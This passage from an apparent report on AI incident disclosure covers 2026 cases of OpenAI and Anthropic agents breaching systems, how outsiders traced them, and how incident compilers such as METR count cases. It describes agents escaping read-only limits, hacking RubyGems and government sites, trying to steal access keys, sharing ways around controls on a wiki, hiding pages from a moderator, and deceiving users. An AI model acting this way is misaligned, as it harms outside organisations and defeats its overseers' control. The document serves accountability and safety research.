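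Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review tests dating back to November 2025. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such breaches.

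### How long each disclosure took

TechRadar's article gives 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's notice, but the documents show 83. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), and OpenAI sent its email on 9 September (10 September in Australia). The article's figure comes from counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Its figure of 72 days for Philadelphia is correct, but covers only the time until Anthropic discovered the tip, nine days before the police heard.

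Brackets show the time elapsed since the event. A dash means none of the accounts above gives a date. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| False tip in Philadelphia (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |
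| One visa application (Anthropic) | May | Late September (4–5 months) | 8 October (130–160 days) | 9 October (131–161 days) |
| 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August 2025, according to PJ Media | Late September (about 13 months) | 8 October (403–433 days) | 9 October (404–434 days) |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | About 23 July (up to 113 days) | – | 30 July (up to 120 days) |
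| Break-ins at three companies (Google) | May | About July (2 months) | – | About September (4 months) |

The Google dates are inferred, as is Anthropic's date of 23 July, which is based on the congressman's question. The dates in the other rows are more certain, and in all of those rows most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. Faster reporting after discovery could have cut about 29 days from the 83-day delay in the Medicare case and nine from the 81-day delay in Philadelphia. The Medicare figure would be higher if OpenAI knew of the breach before 12 August. The developers could have avoided the rest of the delay only by reading their transcripts sooner. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found most of the cases in its October report, during reviews that began in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face or later.

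Victims can also lose evidence during long delays. TechRadar notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Under that policy, Services Australia would have had a week left to save its logs of the break-in when OpenAI's email arrived, and the State Department would have had no logs left from any of the visa applications.

### Reasons to withhold

Developers have good reasons to leave some things out. An incident report that explains exactly how an agent broke into a server could help criminals use the same method elsewhere before others have fixed the flaw. Transcripts can contain personal data or passwords that an agent found. Published test questions may end up in training data, so that later models score well because they have seen the answers.

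It is harder for outsiders to judge whether withholding trade secrets is justified. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". To apply the second criterion, Anthropic itself weighs its own interest against the public's.

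Companies rarely cite legal liability as a reason for withholding information, but it gives them a motive. As Hoefer points out, the most useful incident report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed rules for one of the most sensitive areas. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from biological tests into three tiers:

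- *Public*: the research question, the general method, who took part, which models the evaluators tested, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- *Trusted networks*, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers: detailed methods, full descriptions of how an attacker might cause harm, and detailed interpretation of the results.
- *Private*: specific weaknesses of a model, the training data that made it better at a biological test, and private datasets. Only those responsible for guarding against the risk see this tier, though evaluators can share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

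The tier can depend on the result. For example, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but not if the test revealed a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. Withholding the names protects the public from that risk but makes the models look safer in the published record than they are. Selective publication distorted the record on antidepressants in a similar way. The forum could reduce the distortion by having developers list every test in advance, as drug companies register trials, and mark the ones whose results they withhold.

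The forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Such a claim reveals little that an attacker could use, and people will rely on it when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

### Claims that nobody can reproduce

Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and limit what a developer may claim if it withholds the evidence. They argue that in most machine-learning research, the more important a claim is, the more readers expect to be able to check it, but that more important claims about the safety of the most advanced models are often harder to check. Hardly anyone can rerun the tests behind a statement that a model poses an acceptable risk to society, whereas a standard image-recognition test is open to anyone to rerun.

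One proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would require researchers to list each safety claim in a submitted paper, along with the evidence needed to check it. If they published the prompts, code and scoring rules, they could make the claim at full strength. If the evidence was too dangerous to publish but independent auditors could examine it in confidence, they would have to qualify the claim. If auditors couldn't examine it either, the paper could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

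A conference can require evidence for a claim only in the papers that researchers submit to it. A company can publish the same claim in a system card on its own website without anyone else's approval, and a stricter conference rule might push more claims into system cards. When a developer reports that a dangerous test went well but redacts the evidence, readers can still apply the conference's standard themselves and treat the result as the company's opinion rather than a finding.

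Even the most open developers fall short of this standard. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and another institute tested the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety tests.

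### Judging a redaction

A justified redaction usually comes with a specific reason that someone can check later, such as "We removed the name of the flaw because other sites still have it." "Commercially sensitive," by contrast, can apply to almost anything. In its February risk report, Anthropic redacted both the title and the text of an appendix, so readers can't even tell what it is about.

A developer's reason for withholding information should also justify how much it withholds. Hiding an attack method rarely requires hiding that the attack took place. The August report redacts one incident completely. Anthropic had asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, to check the draft for omissions. Its review described the incident as among the most informative about how well the models' aims match their developer's, and argued that Anthropic could have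 published an account without the sensitive details. Anthropic published this objection and called the review's criticisms fair, but still left the incident out. A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate here, and on this evidence the redaction went further than necessary.

Readers can't see redacted passages, but it helps them to know that someone outside the company, with less to gain from hiding them, has read them. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted passages of its pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) also reviewed the February report's section on the risk that AI systems will automate research, and had access to five passages that the public version omits.

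Whether secrecy is justified also depends on timing and the interests of the affected parties. A server flaw is no longer a reason for secrecy once every affected site has fixed it, so a developer acting in good faith should be willing to say when it will publish the details. Anthropic had a good reason not to name the agencies in its October report, since some of them had asked it not to. That reason no longer applied to the police and the State Department once they had spoken publicly.

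None of these checks works when a document gives no sign that something was left out. OpenAI's email to Services Australia omitted the credentials, and Anthropic's February report omitted the feedback platforms, both without any indication. Outsiders learned what was missing only because each company later published a fuller account.

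## How outsiders detect experiments nobody announced

In 2026 outsiders began to find hazardous runs that no developer had announced. The victim often notices first. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the July intrusion, and Epoch AI gave the agents on its website a decoy address to attack. Ordinary visitors have no reason to go to a decoy, so almost any traffic to it is suspicious. A victim can learn from its logs what an intruder did, but seldom who sent it.

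On 11 and 12 May, unknown accounts uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a community-run site where Ruby programmers share packages of code. RubyGems stopped registering new users for four days, and a member of its security team called the flood a "major malicious attack". Security companies studied the packages but could not work out the motive, because many contained only public documents from British councils' websites. In June, a moderator of DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, began deleting what looked like spam. Nobody publicly linked either episode to an AI company until September.

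### The message board on DSEWiki

After the attack on Hugging Face, a few researchers looked for other stray agents. They asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. In late August, this led Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, to DSEWiki, which people had edited about 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on that wiki.

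The wiki keeps a history of edits, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages. The agents had been answering timed questions by looking things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they got past that restriction. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they posted answers for one another, along with ways around OpenAI's controls. When one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

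The agents first wrote to DSEWiki on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped abruptly on 22 June. The day before, the wiki had received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the message board and intervened. If so, somebody at the company knew of it 75 days before the researchers published on 4 September. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident only "weeks" earlier. Both accounts could be true if the staff who visited in June did not tell senior colleagues until later.

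OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

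Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had already asked OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Once evidence was published, the company confirmed it within a day. Google also disclosed its model's break-ins only when a newspaper asked about them.

### RubyGems

Within hours of the wiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the German researcher who later found more traces at Hugging Face, gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group, Swarmchasers, which by 10 September had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds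 were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not tell which company was responsible for most of them. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

Wiedermann-Moeller was also the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) followed this up in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* by examining the packages, which were still publicly available. The earliest dated from 5 May, and agents uploaded 83 more on 18 June, a month after RubyGems thought the mass uploads had ended. The agents had also run their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a related documentation service.

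The most serious finding was that agents had tried to steal other users' access keys through a flaw that nobody reported until July. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had succeeded. RubyGems confirmed that the method could have worked but found no evidence that anyone had used it successfully, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*.

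OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that its agents had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. The quoted statement confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's but did not mention the keys. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, noted that OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems about the attack before the researchers did. He wrote that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet.

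### Transluce's search of public records

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, searched for agents in the records of services that fetch web pages for other people. One of these, urlquery.net, opens pages in a remote browser so security workers can check suspicious links without risking their own computers (Exame, *O ChatGPT pode hacker governos?*, 2026). Agents used it to reach pages they could not open directly, and many of their requests stayed in its public records.

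Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. A single scan rarely shows whether a person or an agent requested it, so they rely on patterns across scans. On 6 March, for example, somebody tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics, first by requesting the data directly, then through a service that converts web pages to text, and then with a much more elaborate workaround. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same workaround. Many were for the same sources that the agents on DSEWiki sought, and the requests collapsed on the same day as activity on DSEWiki. A person with a script could have made the 6 March requests, but that would not explain well the shared sources and the simultaneous collapse.

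The researchers have higher confidence in the activity from 6 March onwards, about two months before the first RubyGems packages. They have only moderate confidence in bursts of requests from November 2025, which sought old theme-park data and Thai government statistics. Those requests were simpler and may not have come from the same agents. The most recent activity was on 16 September, after OpenAI had confirmed both the wiki and RubyGems cases.

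The agents' methods of getting around restrictions became more aggressive between November and June. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this behavior over one or more training runs, but say the evidence does not prove it. Harder questions or a more capable model could have caused the same change, and only OpenAI's training records could show which explanation is right.

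In three cases the agents tried to hack the site that held the data:

- *University of New Mexico*, 25–26 May: agents looking for a photograph in the digital library sent seven probes for weaknesses, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.
- *Data USA*, a public statistics site, 28 May: agents looking for education data made 12 such requests.
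- *Australian Institute of Health and Welfare*, 20–21 June: agents looking for pharmaceutical data met defences against bots, then downloaded a public file from a server meant for testing.

The researchers linked the second and third cases to the agents from DSEWiki, but not the first. They saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete because urlquery.net also allows private scans. Five days later, in its apology to Australia, OpenAI named the institute among the agencies whose systems its models had entered without authorisation. This supports the attribution and suggests that the incident may have been more serious than it appeared from the public traces.

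A week later the group published a second set of findings, from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that lets visitors save pages. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had used this feature to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The requests included one crude hacking attempt, which failed.

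More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6 percent used settings that matched one question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark. The agents were therefore almost certainly trying to answer that question and had no hacking task. The researchers told the department on 25 September, five days before publishing, and a spokesperson said it had seen no effect on its services.

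The archive also held 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, dated 28 May and 9 June, for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them carried attacks, which apparently failed. The methods resembled those in the other cases, but the researchers did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI. Agents had also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states, sometimes against the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in these records of agents reaching non-public information.

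### Whose agents they were

An investigator attributing an incident has to establish separately which model was acting, who was operating it and which company was responsible. In October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described MiniMax, Grok and GLM models, none of them OpenAI's, that tried to get around website restrictions while somebody ran public benchmarks on them. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, so knowing the model does not identify the operator. Knowing the benchmark does not identify the operator either, since Google wrote the question that the "oai" requests were meant to answer.

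The table compares the main kinds of evidence in the OpenAI cases.

| Evidence | Example | Other possible explanations | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text | A detector rated a sample of RubyGems packages as entirely AI-written | Any model, with any operator | Weak; points to AI but to no company |
| Names | "OpenAIResearcher" on the wiki; "oai" in hundreds of package names | Anyone can type a name, and an agent can be wrong about its maker | Weak alone |
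| Rented servers | 98.5 percent of about 17,000 wiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | Azure has many other customers | Weak alone |
| Shared sources and timing | RubyGems packages in June used the same 49 sources as the wiki agents | Two operators ran the same tasks | Moderate; stronger if the tasks are not public |
| The developer's own tools | OpenAI's web-fetching tool usually read wiki pages minutes after agents wrote them | An outside customer was using OpenAI's models | Strong for the model, weaker for the operator |
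| Staff visits | 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki from 21 June | Staff were investigating a customer | Strong evidence that OpenAI knew |

Xakep's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026) reports 49 shared sources, and Willison found this kind of overlap the most convincing part of the RubyGems case. The appearances of "oai" in package names, author fields and an email address are not independent clues, because agents wrote all three and anyone faking one could easily have faked the others.

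For the wiki, Von Arx and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that an outside customer of OpenAI was running the agents. They counted more than 3,700 agent names over six weeks, and a project of that size would have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. They could not find the tasks in any public benchmark, and they thought the safeguards on OpenAI's public models would have blocked at least one of the agents' methods. This evidence is not proof, but if an outside customer was running the agents, it would also have to be a coincidence that they stopped the day after OpenAI's staff arrived.

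OpenAI's confirmation was still the strongest evidence. In the Hugging Face case, too, the decisive match depended on OpenAI's own files.

*Signed identifiers* would make attribution much less dependent on the developer's goodwill. The developer would keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. Its network would add a code for the run to every request an agent sends, and sign both with the secret key. A website could check the signature with the public key, and nobody without the secret key could forge it. The site's owner could then send the code to the developer, which could find the run and stop it. The signature would have to come from equipment that the agent can't control, or the agent could remove it. Services such as urlquery.net would also have to pass the signature on, because otherwise the target would see only the service's request. A missing signature would not show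 that a request came from a person.

The run code is useful only if the developer still has the transcript, and the website needs its own logs to prove what happened. DSEWiki does not save edits of 64 characters or fewer, so the researchers could not recover some deleted pages. They also lacked the agents' reasoning, held by OpenAI, which would be the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents, found that documentation is inconsistent across the industry, so outsiders can't easily look up how a given agent is supposed to identify itself.

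### What leaves no public trace

Outsiders found these cases because the agents wrote to public sites or sent requests through services with public records. An agent that breaks directly into a private server leaves traces only in the victim's logs and the developer's. Transluce's first report listed three targets but not Australia's Medicare portal, which an OpenAI agent had entered about two days before the attempts on the health institute. Many hazardous experiments do not touch outside systems. Searching the web could not have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off during its contractors' chats, or that OpenAI was trying a more flattering GPT-4o on a few users.

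The cases that outsiders find are also a skewed sample. Searchers who start with the names and phrases of known OpenAI agents will mostly find more OpenAI agents, and agents that label their work "oai" are easier to find than agents that do not. OpenAI's prominence in these findings is therefore poor evidence that its agents misbehave more often than other companies'. Publishing these cases also makes later ones harder to attribute, because anyone can now copy the names and methods to make an attack look like OpenAI's. A report should give a confidence level for each case, as Transluce did with the Canadian requests, and a company that denies responsibility should have to show what it checked.

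### Legal risks for outside researchers

People can read public records without an AI company's permission, but they still have to handle what they find with care. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had written a user's access key into a log on a Vanderbilt University page that anyone could open. Using such a key could be a crime, even for someone investigating what had happened.

Researchers who test the models themselves face more legal risk. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the leading companies' terms of service in effect prohibited independent safety research. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. Researchers might also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, or under a copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. As a result, much of the research came from laboratories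 with direct connections to the companies they assessed. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

The memo proposed a *safe harbour*, a legal promise not to punish research that follows set rules of good faith. Under the proposal, Congress would add generative AI to a bill that already proposed such protection for people who study social media. It would also extend a Defense Department programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws to cover unsafe behaviour by models. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported an exemption from the copyright law, but the memo warned that this would leave the other legal risks in place. Several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

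Klyman and colleagues also claimed that more safety testing adds no safety risk, since hostile governments would look for the same flaws anyway. That was easier to defend in 2024, when most outside testing meant typing requests into a chatbot. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs tested a commercial model as an outsider, and its agents attacked Epoch AI's website. The model's developer could have promised to protect Trajectory Labs' account, but it could not consent on Epoch AI's behalf. A safe harbour for tests of agents would need to require researchers to contain the agents and promptly notify anyone the agents reach. These conditions would add almost no work for a researcher who only questions a chatbot.

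## Independent compilations of incidents

By the autumn of 2026, accounts of misbehaving agents were scattered across company reports, victims' notices, newspapers and volunteers' blogs. Transluce's index of its own investigations had five entries, two of which listed the model and operator as unknown. To find out whether such cases have anything in common, someone has to collect many of them and describe them in the same terms, as Beecher did with 22 medical experiments.

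People who compile incidents first decide where to look and what to include, then merge reports of the same event and code each case, for example by cause and severity. Enkrypt AI, a vendor of AI security tools, does this carefully in its *Agent Incident Registry*. Its staff search by type of source, such as court filings or security write-ups, and never by type of attack, so their categories don't determine what they find. Each record needs a source that they have opened and a verbatim quote from it, and they remove duplicates by hand. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* codes cases by scoring harm in ten categories, and rates how confident readers can be in the classification.

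A quote proves that someone reported an event, but checking what an agent did usually requires the developer's transcripts. Compilers also disagree about what counts as an AI "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had more access to AI companies than any other compiler described here. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on whether agents used inside these companies could escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also supplied non-public information about how their staff used agents and how the agents were monitored.

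The companies kept some control over what became public. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of the announcement, explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence for publication. A company that disliked the result could also decline to take part next time. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the assessment and negotiating the agreements. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though according to its *Featured Research*, companies have given it free access to models.

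The best-known part of the report is a list of 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Only two of them came from companies in confidence, and METR lists those anonymously. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the origin of the rest:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of the models that companies had shared.
- 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Mythos Preview.
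- Three came from an OpenAI blog post.

METR's list of incidents leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR used an AI agent to search documents for public cases and included every incident described in enough detail. It was more selective with its own tests. It had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and it included the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. If it had included them all, the list would have more than 126 entries.

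METR scored each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox. *Deception* is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier, including seven in which it was the agent.

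Of the 44 incidents, 25 (57 percent) involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These shares come from a selection of striking cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

METR also found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably never have made the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. By October, METR was warning that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

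Partly on the basis of these incidents, METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it thought they could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme action to gain long-term power.

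### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database is much older and broader. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on it in 2018, and a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs it. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm from an AI system in the real world, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. By mid-November 2026 the database had assigned incident numbers up to at least 1828. It had already passed 6,000 reports by May, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, which McGregor (2026) presented to a government workshop. There are many more reports than incidents because several articles can describe one incident.

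Most of these incidents have little to do with hazardous experiments. The editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) places 11 of them in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, where Daniel Atherton, the editor, had noticed manipulated videos around the election and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

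The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the whole process. Its software scans news articles, and AI summarises each event and labels it an incident or a *hazard*, an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 events. The hazards included Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The system is fast and covers many countries, but its total is too broad to be much use for estimating how often agents escape from tests.

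Both collections depend mainly on what journalists consider news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that this favours novel or emotional stories and measurable harm, such as a death. Technical failures that hurt nobody are easy to miss. Databases can also take weeks or months to add a case, which is too slow for an emergency.

### Transcripts that users share

People often post screenshots or links to transcripts when an AI model does something alarming. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 183,420 such transcripts from X, dated October 2025 to March 2026. They screened them for signs that a model was covertly pursuing a goal its user didn't want, or for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. They scored each case out of nine, kept those with at least five points and merged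 duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject grew only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may also have been using agents more or giving them longer tasks, and neither figure accounts for that. Users can also fake screenshots or crop out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared links to chatbot conversations much more reliable because users can't edit them.

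The think tank's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The attack on Hugging Face was in the news that month and may have prompted more people to post. A tracker like this can find problems that no company has announced, but it will rarely capture a developer's internal tests, because outsiders don't have the transcripts.

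| Compilation | Run by | What it admits | Size in 2026 | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Agents acting clearly against users' intentions | 44 | Companies that publish detailed accounts |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Real-world harm or near harm from AI | Numbered up to at least 1828 (November) | News coverage and editors' searches |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Harm from AI, and events that could plausibly lead to it | About 18,935 (November) | News coverage and automated labels |
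| Loss of Control Observatory | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | AI systems acting against users' intentions | 1,664 (August) | What users notice and post |

The totals can't be ranked against each other because the compilations have different criteria for including incidents. An agent that fakes a test result inside a laboratory would qualify for METR's list but would normally be too minor to make the news. A fraudster's deepfake would qualify for the AI Incident Database but not for METR's list, because the AI did what its user wanted.

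### One incident or 17,600 actions

Compilers can get very different totals from the same events if they use different units. AISI's accident in July and the attack on Hugging Face are one incident each, but their counts differ greatly if the unit is an agent or an action.

| Case | Incidents | Runs or agents | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | 1 | 10 runs | 19 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 | About 700 agents | About 17,600 |
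| Hugging Face's share of the total | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |

The last column mixes two kinds of action. AISI counted only unsanctioned acts against real people and organisations, and some of those acts took a lot of work. Hugging Face reconstructed the automated steps of an intrusion, most of which would mean little alone. The intrusion was probably the more serious case, but the ratio of 17,600 to 19 does not measure how much more serious it was.

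Compilers also differ on what counts as a single incident. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins in one entry, presumably because one article covered both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats them as separate cases. Epoch AI counted three events in its trouble with Trajectory Labs' agents, but the AI Incident Database filed them under one incident number.

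This helps explain the published totals for July to October 2026. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive who counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts from four developers added that the number was probably over 80 by his own tally of "lab reports and documented instances". He published no list, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from cases that only outsiders reported and how much from splitting cases into smaller units.

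Splitting alone could account for a gap of that size. Six cases that developers acknowledged in those months can be counted by case or by the number of outside organisations and services involved:

| Case | Cases | Organisations or services |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and four other services (OpenAI) | 1 | 5 |
| Australian agencies (OpenAI) | 1 | 4 |
| Break-ins during hacking tests (Anthropic) | 1 | 3 |
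| Visa applications (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 |
| False tip in Philadelphia (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 |
| Break-ins at companies (Google) | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 17 |

The total almost triples, and it rises to 36 if each of the 20 visa applications counts separately. A compiler who required contact with an outside party would drop about half of the incidents in the TechRadar article. One who counted only events that *happened* between July and October would exclude Google's break-ins in May and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal in June.

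The similar figures in California's lawsuit (more than 80 incidents, 27 of them public) cover OpenAI alone. If OpenAI had published 27 incidents, the four developers together would probably have published more than 30 by the same definition, so the two sets of figures should not be used to confirm each other.

### Why the totals give no rate

Anyone compiling incidents also needs the total number of runs to calculate how often agents misbehave. AISI published that number, so outsiders can calculate a rate of 8.2 percent. OpenAI has said only that its evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. The 700 agents that joined the attack would be 3.5 percent of the total if it launched 20,000 and 0.8 percent if it launched 90,000. They were 58 percent of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board.

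Published totals also depend on detection. If a developer carries out *N* runs, agents misbehave in a share *p* of them, and the developer finds and publishes a share *d* of those cases, the published count is about *N* × *p* × *d*. For example, company A might have a million runs, read every transcript and publish all 20 cases it finds, while company B has 50,000 runs, reads a random tenth of its transcripts and publishes all five cases it finds. B's agents misbehave about 50 times as often as A's (in about one run in 1,000, compared with one in 50,000), but A appears worse because it publishes four times as many cases.

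None of the four compilations has these numbers for the whole industry. The 698 incidents from X were 0.4 percent of the transcripts collected, but the researchers had searched for terms associated with misbehaviour, so the other 99.6 percent were not a sample of ordinary use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI became safer, or because journalists wrote more about AI companies' finances.

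Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50 percent year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. Use of AI was also growing quickly in those years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's editors keep revising the counts for past years. The incidents they added between May and July 2026 included a wrongful arrest from 2021.

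Beecher's check of 100 consecutive studies suggests a better method. A compiler could take a random sample of a developer's runs, read every transcript in the sample and publish the number of runs alongside the number of incidents. Those figures would give a rate for ordinary misbehaviour, though a sample of any practical size could miss rare disasters. The method would require the developer's cooperation, because outsiders don't have the transcripts or know how many runs there were.

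### Whether to name the developers

Naming the models and developers in an incident lets readers check the case and lets compilers remove duplicates. If one of the companies behind METR's two anonymous incidents later describes the same event in a system card, outsiders may count it twice. Customers also learn which products to watch. But a company may share a case anonymously that it would otherwise keep secret, and a wrong name is hard to retract. Epoch AI left the models and developers out of its report on Trajectory Labs' agents because it had not verified which were involved. The AI Incident Database did the same in its headline, which named the two organisations but no model.

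Naming developers can also make the most open company look like the worst offender. Of the 24 public incidents on METR's list, 21 came from Anthropic and none from Google or Meta, most likely because Anthropic publishes long system cards that include individual cases. Ranking developers by this list would largely mean ranking them by how much they disclose. McGregor said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

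Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting incidents candidly and from sharing data. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had expected companies and governments to pool their incident records, but that after eight years they mostly had not. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave public compilers with even less information.

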